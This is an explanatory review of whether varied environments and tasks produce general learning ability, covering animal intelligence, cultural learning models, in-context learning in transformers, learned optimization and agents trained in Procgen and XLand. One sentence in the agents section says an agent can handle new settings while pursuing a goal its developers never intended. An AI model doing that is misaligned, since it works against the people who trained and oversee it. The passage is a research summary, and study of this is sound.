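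General bodily health is probably not the whole explanation. In one study, researchers gave 43 mice a set of learning tasks and took 21 other measurements, including balance, grip strength and running speed. The mice's g was unrelated to their physical condition, though it was related to how much they explored. Mutations that mainly affect the brain could still be part of the explanation.

The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that human flexibility comes from many specialised mechanisms working together. When a problem recurs over many generations, selection can build in a fast and reliable solution. A purely general problem-solver would have too many possibilities to consider. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, it would have to compare a million plans before acting.

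Burkart and colleagues accept that general abilities need guidance, but think selection can supply it without building in the whole solution. Human babies prefer to look at faces, for example, which directs their attention without fixing what they learn. Young animals that follow their mothers end up near food and can work out for themselves how to eat it.

The clearest way to separate the two views would be to train animals on a problem in one domain and see whether they can apply the solution in another. If g reflects general intelligence, the individuals with the highest g should transfer solutions best. If it only reflects shared genes or healthy nerve cells, scores could correlate without any transfer. Nobody had run this test on rodents or primates when Burkart and colleagues wrote.

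The closest evidence comes from experiments that train one ability and measure the effect on others. Researchers gave mice extensive practice at tasks that taxed their working memory, which holds information for immediate use. The practice raised the mice's g, mainly by making them better at ignoring distractions. Shared mutations can't explain this, because practice doesn't change an animal's genes. The evidence from people is weaker. Ruben Arslan and colleagues cite a review that concluded existing studies can't establish that training one mental ability improves very different ones.

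Even if the result were clearly positive, control of attention could still be one specialised mechanism that many others use, much as one word processor can handle every document on a computer. Cosmides and Tooby would then be right about how the mind is built, but the individual would still have an ability that helps with different kinds of problems. The two sides would still disagree about how much behaviour depends on such shared mechanisms.

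Practice can make a slowly learned skill as fast and automatic as an inborn response, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't. An observer who met only the first group could easily mistake this learned habit for an inherited mechanism.

### Food, rivals and partners

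Burkart and colleagues agree with the expensive brain hypothesis that a large brain must make up for the energy it uses, so being useful isn't enough. A demanding social life doesn't always produce general intelligence either. Hyenas do about as well as the larger monkeys and apes at social tasks, but there is no evidence that they are unusually good at other tasks. Marmosets and their relatives do better than capuchins and squirrel monkeys at social problems but worse at physical ones.

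Comparisons between species also leave the direction of cause unclear, since large groups might favour large brains or large brains might make large groups possible. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to avoid this problem with a model in which a growing female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses energy, but it also learns and stores skills that help her get more. How she divides her energy at each age can evolve.

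González-Forero and Gardner used published estimates of how much energy the human brain needs, then tried different mixtures of four kinds of challenge. The table shows the mixture that best matched the adult brain and body size of *Homo sapiens*.

| Challenge | What success depends on | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Her own skill | 60% |
| Cooperative | Her skill and a partner's | 30% |
| Competition between groups | Her skill and a partner's, against two rivals | 10% |
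| Competition between individuals | Her skill against one rival's | About 0% |

With this mixture, the model produced an adult brain of 1.28 kg, compared with about 1.3 kg in real women. It also closely matched the ages at which people stop growing and start to reproduce, but was less accurate about brain size in early childhood.

The shares describe how often a female faces each type of challenge, not how much each type contributed to brain growth. Cooperation made brains smaller in the model, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills and save energy. So ecological challenges enlarged the brain, while social challenges, which made up 40% of the total, limited its growth. Frequent competition could also prevent brain growth. When rivals had large brains, getting energy became so difficult that it was better to stay small and reproduce early.

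The result also depends on how quickly the returns from skill diminish. If each new unit of skill adds 90% as much energy as the one before, the eleventh adds about a third as much as the first and may still be worth learning. If each unit adds only half as much as the one before, the eleventh adds about a thousandth as much as the first. In the model, human-sized brains and bodies evolved only when returns diminished slowly. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have slowed the decline in returns, because a child surrounded by skilled people always has something useful left to learn.

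But the model doesn't include culture, so this remains speculative, as McElreath (2018) notes in *Sizing up human brain evolution*. He also points out that some predictions are sensitive to details such as exactly how skill leads to reproductive success, and that researchers have few measurements of how fast skills improve with age. The model aims to explain only human brains, so it has no clear implications for intelligence in other species. The 60% figure also isn't evidence for variability selection, because the difficulty of an "ecological" challenge in the model doesn't change.

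*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) used a later version of the model to reproduce the growth in brain size across seven hominin species without direct selection for larger brains. Selection acted instead on egg-producing follicles that mature late in development, and brains grew because the two traits were genetically correlated. Ecology and culture still mattered because they helped produce that correlation. If closely related models can explain the same growth so differently, matching fossil brain sizes is weak evidence for either explanation.

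### When is it worth copying others?

In *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (1996), Boyd and Richerson report that, in their earlier models, selection favours relying on copying others when learning alone is demanding or unreliable and environments are "variable, but not too variable". As with the parental information in Kronholm's simulations, conditions must change too quickly for genetic adaptation to keep up but slowly enough for a parent's or neighbour's knowledge to stay useful.

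The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988) that selection can favour copying without making the population any better off. Suppose the right behaviour adds 1 to fitness, and learning it alone always works but subtracts 0.3, for a net gain of 0.7. Copiers avoid that loss by imitating a random member of the previous generation. In each generation there is a 10% chance that the environment changes and makes all the old behaviour wrong.

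| Copiers in the population | Average payoff of a copier | Average payoff of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The first copiers do very well, because almost everyone they imitate has recently checked what works. As copiers spread, more of them imitate other copiers, whose behaviour may be generations out of date. They stop spreading when they make up about 74% of the population, because copying is then no better than learning for oneself. At that point the average payoff is 0.7, the same as before anyone copied.

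Copying can raise the average payoff if individuals use it selectively. Suppose everyone copies first, can tell at once whether the behaviour works, and learns alone only if it doesn't. Learning alone then reduces their payoff by 0.3 only in the 10% of generations when the environment has changed, so the average is 0.97. Copying can also raise the average if people improve what they copy and pass on the improved version.

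Too much environmental change can make a population collapse even if its members can both copy others and learn for themselves. Bullinaria (2018) simulated such populations in *Evolution of learning strategies in changing environments* and found that they became increasingly likely to collapse at some levels of variability.

### Solutions stored outside any one brain

Boyd and Richerson point out that the same kind of brain lets the !Kung live in the Kalahari desert, the Inuit in the Arctic and the Aché in the forests of Paraguay. No individual could invent all the tools and knowledge needed to live in any one of these places. Each population has accumulated them over many generations, and its children learn them.

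A lineage can be flexible even if its members can't each solve every new problem, as long as someone occasionally finds a solution and others can copy it. Different people can remember different solutions, and they can also store them in writing, which developers now use to train language models. Human success in varied habitats is therefore poor evidence of how well any one person solves new problems.

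Culture might reduce the need for general intelligence. Andrew Whiten notes that wild chimpanzees crack nuts only in the far west of Africa, which suggests that very few could invent the skill. But chimpanzees that had never cracked a nut learned to by watching one that could. Once the skill is established, selection no longer favours the intelligence needed to invent it. Children go further and copy even actions that visibly contribute nothing, which looks like the opposite of reasoning.

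Burkart and colleagues think culture has favoured general intelligence overall. An animal that learns from others turns extra brain tissue into useful skills more reliably, so a larger brain is more likely to be worth the energy it uses. Copying also usually requires practice and trial and error, which would favour individual learning too. Primate species that learn more from each other tend to innovate more and have larger brains, but these correlations can't show that social learning came first. Octopuses also solve unfamiliar problems, even though they mostly live alone and die young.

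Accumulated culture is surprisingly rare, given how useful it seems. Many animals have simple traditions, but these usually involve things that individuals could learn alone. A young monkey that follows its mother to a fruit tree may learn to eat the fruit without watching how she does it. Each youngster starts from scratch, so improvements don't build up. Boyd and Richerson argue that improvements can build up only if animals learn new behaviour by watching others. Capuchin monkeys are clever and sociable, but they didn't learn this way in the experiments Boyd and Richerson reviewed, so intelligence and social living are apparently not enough to produce this kind of learning.

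Boyd and Richerson's model of a single skill suggests why the ability rarely evolves. Each learner watches n members of the previous generation, copies the skill if any of them has it, and otherwise tries to learn it alone. Watching can spread from rarity if

(1 − s) × (1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>) × (D(1 − p) + C) > K,

where s is the chance that the environment changes in a generation, p is the chance of learning the skill alone, D is the skill's value, C is what copying saves compared with learning alone, and K is the fitness lost by having the ability to copy.

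Suppose n is 2, D is 1, C is 0.1 and K is 0.2. If half of individuals can learn the skill alone, the left side is 0.45 × (1 − s), so learning by watching spreads unless the environment changes in more than about 56% of generations. If only 1% can learn it alone, the left side is at most 0.02, and learning by watching can't spread because the first individuals able to do it would almost never see anyone with the skill.

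Yet if everyone could already learn by watching, the rare skill would spread quickly. In an unchanging environment, 1% of the population would have it in the first generation and 92% by the eighth. Learning by watching is therefore most valuable for difficult skills, but those skills can't explain how the ability first evolved. Boyd and Richerson mention that it could have begun as a by-product of another human trait, such as complex vocal communication.

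Climate may have affected how long traditions stayed useful. If abrupt shifts happened about once every 50 generations, a skill that took eight generations to spread would have been useful for most of the time between shifts. But other primates in the same places had the same interval between shifts. In the example of the difficult skill, the ability to learn by watching can't start to evolve at any rate of environmental change, even zero.

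## How varied must training tasks be before a network stops relying on stored answers?

In small experiments, networks have needed from about a hundred to more than 16,000 training tasks before they learned to solve new tasks instead of relying on those they had memorised. The number depends on how quickly a network memorises, how much it can store and how long it trains. Even many tasks may not be enough if they are too alike, and a network that has learned a general method can lose it with further training.

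### When a network should not learn

Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, applied Stephens's question about when learning is an advantage to neural networks. Their simplest task offers a choice between two "arms", like the levers of two slot machines. The safe arm always pays 0. The uncertain arm has an average payoff, μ, which is drawn once for each life of T pulls from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ<sub>p</sub>. Each pull of this arm pays μ plus random noise with standard deviation σ<sub>l</sub>. The uncertain arm is therefore usually worse, and an agent has to risk losses to find out whether it is better in the current life.

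The agent explores by pulling the uncertain arm n times, then uses whichever arm looks better for the rest of its life. The best n is the one that maximises

−n + (T − n) × E[μ × p(μ̂ > 0)],

where μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after exploring, p(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that this estimate is positive, and E is the average over all possible lives. Exploring loses 1 per pull on average, which gives the −n. The rest is the average gain from switching to the uncertain arm when it looks good.

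When σ<sub>p</sub> is 1 and σ<sub>l</sub> is 5, the uncertain arm is better in about 16% of lives, but its payoffs are very noisy. The table shows the agent's average total payoff.

| Exploratory pulls (n) | Life of 100 pulls | Life of 1,100 pulls | Life of 10,000 pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −4.9 | −4.0 | +4.6 |
| 25 | −23 | +2.0 | +226 |
| 100 | −100 | −41 | +486 |

In a life of 100 pulls, the agent should take the safe arm every time, even though this is wrong in 16% of lives, because finding out which kind of life it is in would lose more reward on average than it would gain. In a life of 10,000 pulls, it should explore thoroughly.

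As lives get longer, the best number of exploratory pulls jumps from zero to about 25 instead of rising one pull at a time. In a life of 1,100 pulls, exploring 25 times is slightly better than not exploring, but exploring five times is worse than either. After only five noisy results, the agent switches arms in fewer than 1% of lives, so it almost never recovers what it lost by exploring.

Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks, which keep a memory of past steps, on many combinations of σ<sub>p</sub> and σ<sub>l</sub>. At each step, a network received its last choice, the payoff and the time. The outer loop adjusted the network's weights only between lives. The trained networks explored about as much as was optimal under the formula. Where exploring was not worthwhile, they learned a hard-coded heuristic of always taking the safe arm, even in lives where the other arm was better.

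Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks on the same task near the border, with lives of 100 pulls and conditions that slightly favoured learning. The networks differed only in their random starting points, but one group never tried the uncertain arm, while the other explored and learned. An average over all 1,000 would have hidden this split. Far from the border, the networks all ended up with similar strategies.

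Evolution could get stuck in the same way. If a mutant that explores a little does worse than one that doesn't explore at all, selection may keep a fixed habit even where learning would be better.

The same pattern appeared in a maze of 6 × 6 squares with three hidden rewards. The smallest reward was always in the same place, the medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest in any of 11. The larger rewards moved between lives but not within one, and the agent went back to its starting point after collecting a reward. Networks trained with short lives walked straight to the smallest reward every time. Those with longer lives searched for the medium reward, and those with the longest lives searched for the largest. The mazes were equally varied for all the networks, so the difference came from lifespan. Networks also collected less reward per step when their lives in the test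 were much shorter or longer than in training.

So variety favours learning only if the learner has time to use what it finds out. Because each life had a new value of μ, these experiments can't show how many different tasks a network must be trained on before it learns a general method.

### Choosing among stored tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied that number directly. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, to learn in context. Each task was a list of eight numbers, w. The network saw a list of eight random inputs, x, and had to predict an output,

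y = w·x + noise,

where w·x means multiplying each input by the matching number in w and adding the results. A prompt contained up to 16 examples from one task, and the network had to work out from them how to predict the next output. The researchers chose a fixed set of M tasks before training but used new inputs in every prompt. The network therefore couldn't memorise the outputs, but it could memorise the M tasks.

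If only those M tasks exist, the best estimate of w is a weighted average of the stored tasks,

ŵ = Σ p<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>,

where p<sub>i</sub> is proportional to exp(−Σ(y<sub>j</sub> − w<sub>i</sub>·x<sub>j</sub>)² / 2σ²), the sum inside the brackets runs over the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A stored task that fits the examples well gets nearly all the weight. If w could instead be any list of numbers from a normal distribution, the best estimate comes from ridge regression,

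ŵ = (X<sup>T</sup>X + σ²I)<sup>−1</sup>X<sup>T</sup>y,

where X holds the inputs so far, y holds their outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This finds the line of best fit, with a slight pull towards zero.

Suppose each task is a single number, the network has stored the tasks 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.25. The network is then given an example from a new task, w = 2, with x = 1 and y = 2. The stored-task formula gives almost all the weight to 1, the closer stored task, and its estimate never exceeds 1, however many examples the network gets. Ridge regression estimates 1.6 after one example and 1.88 after four. The network resembles a plastic animal if it follows the stored-task formula and a learner if it follows ridge regression.

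With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved almost exactly like the stored-task formula and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, its behaviour moved towards ridge regression, and it did much better on new tasks than the stored-task formula would have.

To test whether the network had changed its method, the researchers kept the number of tasks the same and trained on more examples of each. With up to about 16,000 tasks (2<sup>14</sup>), extra training made the network rely more on the stored tasks and do worse on new ones. With about 33,000 (2<sup>15</sup>) or more, extra training made the network behave more like ridge regression, so the threshold was between these two numbers.

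The result above the threshold is surprising because training rewards accuracy only on the training tasks, and the stored-task formula is more accurate on those. The network also had plenty of chances to memorise the tasks, since the main experiments used 128 million prompts, or about 3,900 per task when there were 2<sup>15</sup> tasks.

The training tasks also did not have to fill the space of possible tasks. When Raventós and colleagues used 8, 16 and 32 numbers per task, the threshold roughly doubled each time, from about 2<sup>14</sup> to 2<sup>15</sup> to 2<sup>16</sup> tasks. If each number could take only a high or a low value, covering every combination would take 256 tasks with 8 numbers but over four billion with 32.

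A smaller transformer switched earlier, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Penalising large weights also lowered the threshold, although it made predictions worse. Both results seem to suggest that a network learns a general method partly because it runs out of room for stored tasks, but later experiments found that this doesn't fully explain the switch.

### A race between memorising and generalising

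Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, used a task that makes it easy to tell whether a network is recalling a memorised answer or copying one from the prompt. They randomly assigned one of two labels to each item in a set. In each prompt, the network saw 100 labelled items, then a copy of one of them without its label. It could recall the label from training or find the matching item in the prompt and copy its label. They could test for copying with new items, and for memorisation with old items that had no match in the prompt.

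With far fewer than about 10,000 items, the network memorised and never learned to copy, and with far more it did the reverse. Near 10,000, some runs ended up memorising and others copying, but runs rarely ended with a mixture, much as with Lange and Sprekeler's networks near their border.

Nguyen and Reddy explain this as a race between two largely separate parts of the network. The part that memorises takes longer when there are more items to learn. The part that copies improves very slowly at first and then very suddenly, and its early progress doesn't depend directly on the number of items. In their simplified model, it grows at a rate proportional to

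c / N,

where N is the number of items in the prompt and c is the average probability that the memorising part still gives to the wrong label. At the start c is about 0.5. Once the memorising part is 99% sure of each label, c is 0.01 and the copying part grows 50 times more slowly. Few errors remain for it to correct, so training hardly changes it. If memorising is slow enough, the copying part takes off before this happens.

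The time a network takes to learn a method that doesn't rely on stored answers is extremely sensitive to its starting weights, which explains why runs near the threshold end so differently. In this network, the threshold depended on the speed of memorising rather than on limited storage capacity. Nguyen and Reddy note that other designs could run out of capacity first.

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found both kinds of limit in one network. Their tasks were Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. The network could either identify which stored chain had produced the sequence, or estimate the probabilities by counting which states had followed the current one so far.

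The general method appeared only with more than about 94 chains. In 64 runs with 94 chains, networks either learned it early or had still not learned it after 50,000 training steps. To check that a race between memorising and learning the general method caused this threshold, Gibson and colleagues changed the speed of each. Slowing only the growth of the general circuit roughly doubled the number of chains needed. Giving the network each chain's identity made memorising faster and raised the number about tenfold. Neither change affected how much the network could store.

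Capacity seems to set a much higher limit. With more than 94 chains but fewer than several thousand, the network learned the general method, then gradually replaced it with stored chains. The replacement took longer with more chains, and the researchers estimate that with about 7,000 it would never happen. A separate estimate, based on the share of chains the network memorised, gave about 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations. In a simplified version of the circuit that stores chains, removing one layer from the part that turns a recognised chain into a prediction cut the limit tenfold.

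This explains why a network's size can matter even if speed determines which method appears first. A network trained on a few hundred chains can learn a general method and still have ample capacity to memorise them all later.

### Accuracy, complexity and fading

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, describe the same changes as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. A general rule such as ridge regression is short, while a list of stored tasks gets longer with each task. The list, however, predicts the training tasks more accurately. In their model, a network starts with a preference for the simpler method and gives it up as evidence for the more accurate one builds up. The logarithm of the odds in favour of stored tasks is

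γN<sup>1−α</sup>ΔL − C,

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much more accurately the stored tasks predict the training data, and C is a penalty for their extra complexity. The values of γ and α describe how quickly evidence builds up.

Early in training N is small, so the penalty dominates and the general method wins. Later the evidence can outweigh the penalty, and the network switches to stored tasks. The switch comes when

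N = (C / γΔL)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>.

If α is 0.5 and doubling the number of tasks doubles C while nothing else changes, the general method lasts four times as long. It may last even longer, because the two methods make similar predictions when many tasks are stored, which also shrinks ΔL. Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed that the time to the switch grows faster than the number of tasks.

They tested the model on regression, on labelled items and on guessing the mix of coloured balls in an urn. In each setting they fitted only γ, α and a third number that sets the weight given to complexity. The model then predicted the transformers' outputs very closely, including for numbers of tasks and training steps left out of the fit. Wider networks memorised more, and the model could reproduce this by giving complexity less weight.

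The close fit doesn't show that networks measure complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each method's complexity as the smallest file size they could get by compressing its code and data, and they acknowledge that what is simple for a compression program may not be simple for a transformer. Networks could also appear to favor simple methods only because they learn them faster.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, predict when each method appears without fitting any numbers to the networks. Their training documents are strings of random words. Each document has one of D topics, and each topic has its own frequencies for a vocabulary of K words. The general method is to count words, and it gives a word the probability

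(times it has appeared + 1) / (words so far + K).

With a vocabulary of 32, a word that has appeared three times among the first ten words gets a probability of 4/42, or about 10%. This rule works for any topic. The specialised method identifies which of the D training topics the document has and uses that topic's word frequencies.

The amount of data needed to learn the counting rule depends on the vocabulary size and document length, but not on the number of topics. Learning the topics takes more than about D × K words of training data, the number of topics times the vocabulary size, because the network must estimate the frequency of each word in each topic. With a 32-word vocabulary and 128-word documents, 512 topics require more than 16,384 words, or 128 documents, and 8,192 topics require more than 2,048 documents. So the more topics there are, the longer the network must train before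 it has enough data to learn a better method than the counting rule.

Trained transformers followed these predictions closely. Their performance on new topics improved at first, then got worse once the training data passed D × K words. Kouvaris and colleagues' simulated creatures similarly came to overfit their past environments. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general method must eventually fade unless something limits the network's size or training.

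Their conclusion seems to conflict with Raventós and colleagues' finding that, above the threshold, extra training made the network more general. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller transformer for two million steps without seeing a reversal. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute that finding because their urn networks moved slowly towards stored tasks even when there were very many of them. The regression networks may have been drifting towards stored tasks too slowly to notice, or may have had too little capacity to store so many.

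A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation. Raventós and colleagues' network had to learn 2<sup>15</sup> tasks of eight numbers each, or about 262,000 numbers, and it saw about two billion examples. If a rule like Cagnetta and Christensen's applies to regression, that many examples was far more than enough to identify every task.

Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, solved the equations that describe the whole course of training for one layer of simplified attention, the operation that lets a transformer compare parts of its input. Error on new tasks rose during training when there were few training tasks and fell when there were many. However, each training example in their model has its own task, so adding tasks also adds data.

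### Many tasks or different tasks?

All these experiments drew the new tasks from the same range as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested networks outside that range in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They also used regression, with ten numbers per task. You can picture each task as an arrow from the centre of a sphere to its surface. They trained each network only on arrows within a certain angle of a fixed direction, then tested it on arrows pointing elsewhere. An angle of 90° covers half the sphere, and 180° covers all of it.

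A network can stop relying on stored answers and still be a specialist. In the main experiment, every prompt had a new task, so the networks couldn't store individual tasks. Even so, networks trained on angles below about 120° did well only within their training range. Above about 120°, they did almost equally well everywhere, including on arrows pointing the opposite way from the centre of that range. With noisy outputs, the threshold was about 135°.

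The threshold stayed near 120° whether tasks had three numbers or ten, and whether the network had two layers or ten. In three dimensions, a range of 120° covers three-quarters of the sphere's surface. In ten dimensions, it covers about 94%, because most of the surface lies close to the equator. The threshold therefore depended on how widely the training directions were spread, not on what share of all possible tasks they covered. But in the ten-dimensional experiments, the untrained region was only a small part of all possible tasks.

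Goddard and colleagues then varied the number of tasks and their spread together, training 480 networks on between 4 and 2,048 tasks.

| Training tasks | What the network could do |
|---|---|
| Few | Solve only the training tasks |
| Many, but similar | Solve new tasks within the training range |
| Many, and widely spread | Solve new tasks in any direction |

The effect of spreading training tasks over a wider range also depends on how many tasks there are. Networks trained on a few tasks scattered over a wide range did badly on new tasks even within that range, presumably because the gaps between the training tasks were too large.

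In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyze coverage mathematically using a simplified network. Its training tasks come from several low-dimensional subspaces, such as flat planes within a larger space. The network can solve any task that is a combination of training tasks, even in regions where it had no training tasks, but it can't solve tasks that point outside their span. For example, a network trained on north–south and east–west tasks could solve a north-east task but not an upward one.

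Span alone can't explain the 120° threshold in Goddard and colleagues' networks. Even a 15° range contains ten arrows in independent directions, which can be combined to produce any other arrow, so by that standard all of their networks were trained on enough variety. The simplified network may generalise more readily than a full transformer, or the difference may arise because its training tasks were balanced around zero, while Goddard and colleagues' tasks all leaned towards one side.

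Variety can also speed up training. Networks often make no visible progress on these tasks for a long time and then improve suddenly. Kwon and colleagues found that this delay was shorter when the training tasks came from several overlapping subspaces than when they came from a single larger one. The network spends most of the delay learning what the tasks have in common, then quickly learns how they differ. The benefit depends on the tasks sharing structure, as it did when Parter and colleagues evolved circuits towards goals with common subgoals.

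### Does generality reduce accuracy?

Levins's generalists often do worse than specialists in the specialists' own conditions, and the same can be true of networks. When Goddard and colleagues' networks had only a few examples of a new task, those trained on a narrow range of tasks beat the standard method of fitting a line, as long as the new task was in that range. Training had already narrowed down the likely answers, whereas a general method starts without that information. With more examples, this advantage shrank, and the networks trained on the narrowest range ended up less accurate than the standard method.

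Whether training on more tasks makes a network less accurate on those tasks may depend on how it learns. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) divided a fixed total of 1.2 million prompts among 24 to 192 tasks, in which the outputs followed curves instead of straight lines. With more tasks, the gap between performance on new tasks and performance on training tasks narrowed. A learner that used fixed features of the input became less accurate on its training tasks as this happened, while one that could learn its own features mainly improved on new tasks.

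### From toy tasks to language

The thresholds in these experiments count different things, so no single figure carries over to a larger model.

| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Threshold for a general method |
|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues, main network | Regression tasks | 16,384 to 32,768 |
| Raventós and colleagues, smaller network | Regression tasks | 2,048 to 4,096 |
| Nguyen and Reddy | Labelled items | About 10,000 |
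| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains | About 94 to appear, perhaps 5,000 to 7,000 to last |

Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to sort a language model's training text into tasks or measure their diversity. A recipe and a chemistry procedure might count as one task or two, so researchers can't tell whether a language model has passed a threshold of task diversity. They also can't easily tell whether a task that looks new to them resembles something the model has stored. In a toy experiment, by contrast, researchers know every training task and can calculate exactly what a network that relied only on stored tasks would answer.

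The general methods in these experiments are also very narrow. Ridge regression can fit any straight-line relationship, but it is one method for one kind of problem, and the researchers knew it in advance. A network that finds this method has learned how to learn within a family of tasks, much as Kozielska and Weissing's simulated animals learned which cues indicated good food. This does not show that the network can handle a problem for which it has no suitable method, or carry an ability from one domain to another.

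This limit often appears when something other than the choice of task changes. Goddard and colleagues cite work in which transformers failed on inputs from a different range than in training, although their own tests suggest that more varied inputs might help. They also cite work in which transformers trained on diverse tasks still largely failed when the relationship between inputs and outputs was of a different kind from any in training.

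## Do agents trained in many environments gain a general ability to reach goals?

Agents trained in more environments usually do better in new, similar ones, though adding environments sometimes lowers their performance. Most experiments measure only scores, which can't show whether an agent has learned a general way of reaching goals or a larger collection of habits. An agent can also handle new settings well while pursuing a goal its developers never intended.

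### Why variety might favour search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued that training on diverse tasks should favour networks that search for solutions. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. By this definition, a chess program that compares possible moves is an optimizer, but a bottle cap is not, even though its designer chose the shape that best holds water in. A "mesa-optimizer" is their term for a trained network that is itself an optimizer.

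Training can tune a set of heuristics in advance, or it can build a search procedure that the network runs whenever it meets a situation. The heuristics have to cover every situation, whereas the search only has to solve the current one. Hubinger and colleagues measure the work of finding good behaviour in bits, where each bit halves the number of options left. The work that goes into each situation is

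(P − f(x)) / N + x,

where P is all the work that training can do, N is the number of situations, x is the work the network does by searching, and f(x) is the work training must do to build that search. Whatever training has left over goes into heuristics, and the N situations share it equally.

Suppose P is 10,000 bits and f(x) is x². The table shows the best amount of search.

| Situations (N) | Best amount of search | Tuning per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
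|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Search adds almost nothing with ten situations but accounts for all of the performance with a thousand. A network without search would use only a tenth as much computation per action.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that a search procedure can be simpler than the behaviour it produces. A list of every turn in one long maze might be longer than a program that can solve any maze. If so, even training on a single maze could produce a general maze-solver.

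### Why stored heuristics may be cheaper

The formula assumes that each situation needs completely different behaviour, which is rarely true. If a thousand situations fall into ten groups, and each group can be handled with its own single heuristic, N is effectively ten and search is hardly worth building. The number of environments can therefore grow a lot without creating much need for search.

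Search also takes time whenever a network uses it, while a heuristic gives an answer immediately. Hubinger and colleagues accept that developers usually use far more computation to train a network than to run it, which favours developing heuristics in advance. They expect a penalty on slow networks to favour heuristics, and a penalty on complicated networks to favour search. Language models that reason at length before acting use more computation when they run, so the objection that search is slow probably applies less to them than to the networks of 2019.

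Even if a search procedure would work best, training may not find it, because a partly built one may be useless and gradient descent may therefore never build the rest. Lange and Sprekeler's networks faced a similar obstacle when they had to learn to explore.

Hubinger and colleagues chose to offer theoretical considerations rather than run experiments. They thought learned search would appear mainly in more advanced systems, and that researchers would find it hard to tell whether a given network was searching.

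### Thousands of game levels

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured how much variety agents needed to play levels they had never seen. They built Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games in which a program generates an almost unlimited supply of levels. They trained each agent on 100 to 100,000 levels of one game, then tested it on new levels of that game.

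OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* reports that in almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. In every game, agents needed roughly 500 to 1,000 training levels before they started to cope with new ones. They needed as many as 10,000 to do about as well on new levels as on the levels they trained on.

In many games, agents trained on more levels eventually did better even on the levels they had trained on. Cobbe and colleagues suggest this is because a large set of levels contains a natural progression from easy to hard. By contrast, breadth usually reduces a generalist's performance in familiar conditions.

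Another experiment showed that success in training can be misleading. Agents played the same sequence of levels every time, moving on only when they completed a level. In most games they became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

Larger networks generalised better in Procgen, whereas Raventós and colleagues' larger transformer needed more tasks before it stopped relying on memorised ones. This may be because the Procgen games were hard to learn, and the smallest network almost completely failed to train. Extra capacity may help a network interpret the screen as well as memorise levels.

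Procgen agents that succeeded on new levels had generalized only within a single game. The rules, controls and kinds of object stayed the same from level to level, so good heuristics for that game would have been enough to succeed.

### Billions of tasks

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA), described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), learned in a simulated 3D space called XLand. Each task combined a world, which is a layout of terrain and objects, with a game, which set the goal and the rules for what happened when objects came together. AdA had to discover some of these rules. It could attempt a task several times and remember earlier attempts, so it could adapt without any change to its weights.

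The researchers compared agents trained on two pools of tasks.

| Pool | Worlds | Games | Possible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4,000 | 50,000 | 200 million |
| Large | 50,000 | 500,000 | 25 billion |

Agents of the same size scored higher on new tasks after training on the large pool than after training on the small one. The improvement was especially clear at the 20th percentile, which reflects performance on tasks the agent finds difficult. The larger of two networks gained more from the extra tasks, and the researchers suspect that large networks are especially likely to overfit a small pool.

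The large pool had 125 times as many tasks, but only 12.5 times as many worlds and 10 times as many games. Most of the added tasks were therefore new combinations of parts that also appeared in other tasks. Parter and colleagues' circuits also benefited from this kind of variety, but comparing the two pools can't separate the effect of new combinations from that of new parts.

The complexity of the tasks mattered as well as their number. When the researchers compared two sets with the same number of tasks, increasing network size helped less with the simpler set. The length of training episodes also mattered. Agents trained with up to six attempts per task stopped improving after 13 attempts in the test. Agents trained with up to 24 attempts, and with a longer memory, kept adapting for more than half an hour. Lange and Sprekeler similarly found that networks with longer lifetimes learned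 to explore more.

AdA is better evidence of a general ability than the Procgen agents, because it experimented with unfamiliar rules and changed its behaviour in response to what it found. But the new tasks it faced still came from XLand, and even when people demonstrated a task, AdA could not overcome the limits of its training tasks.

### Environments for language models

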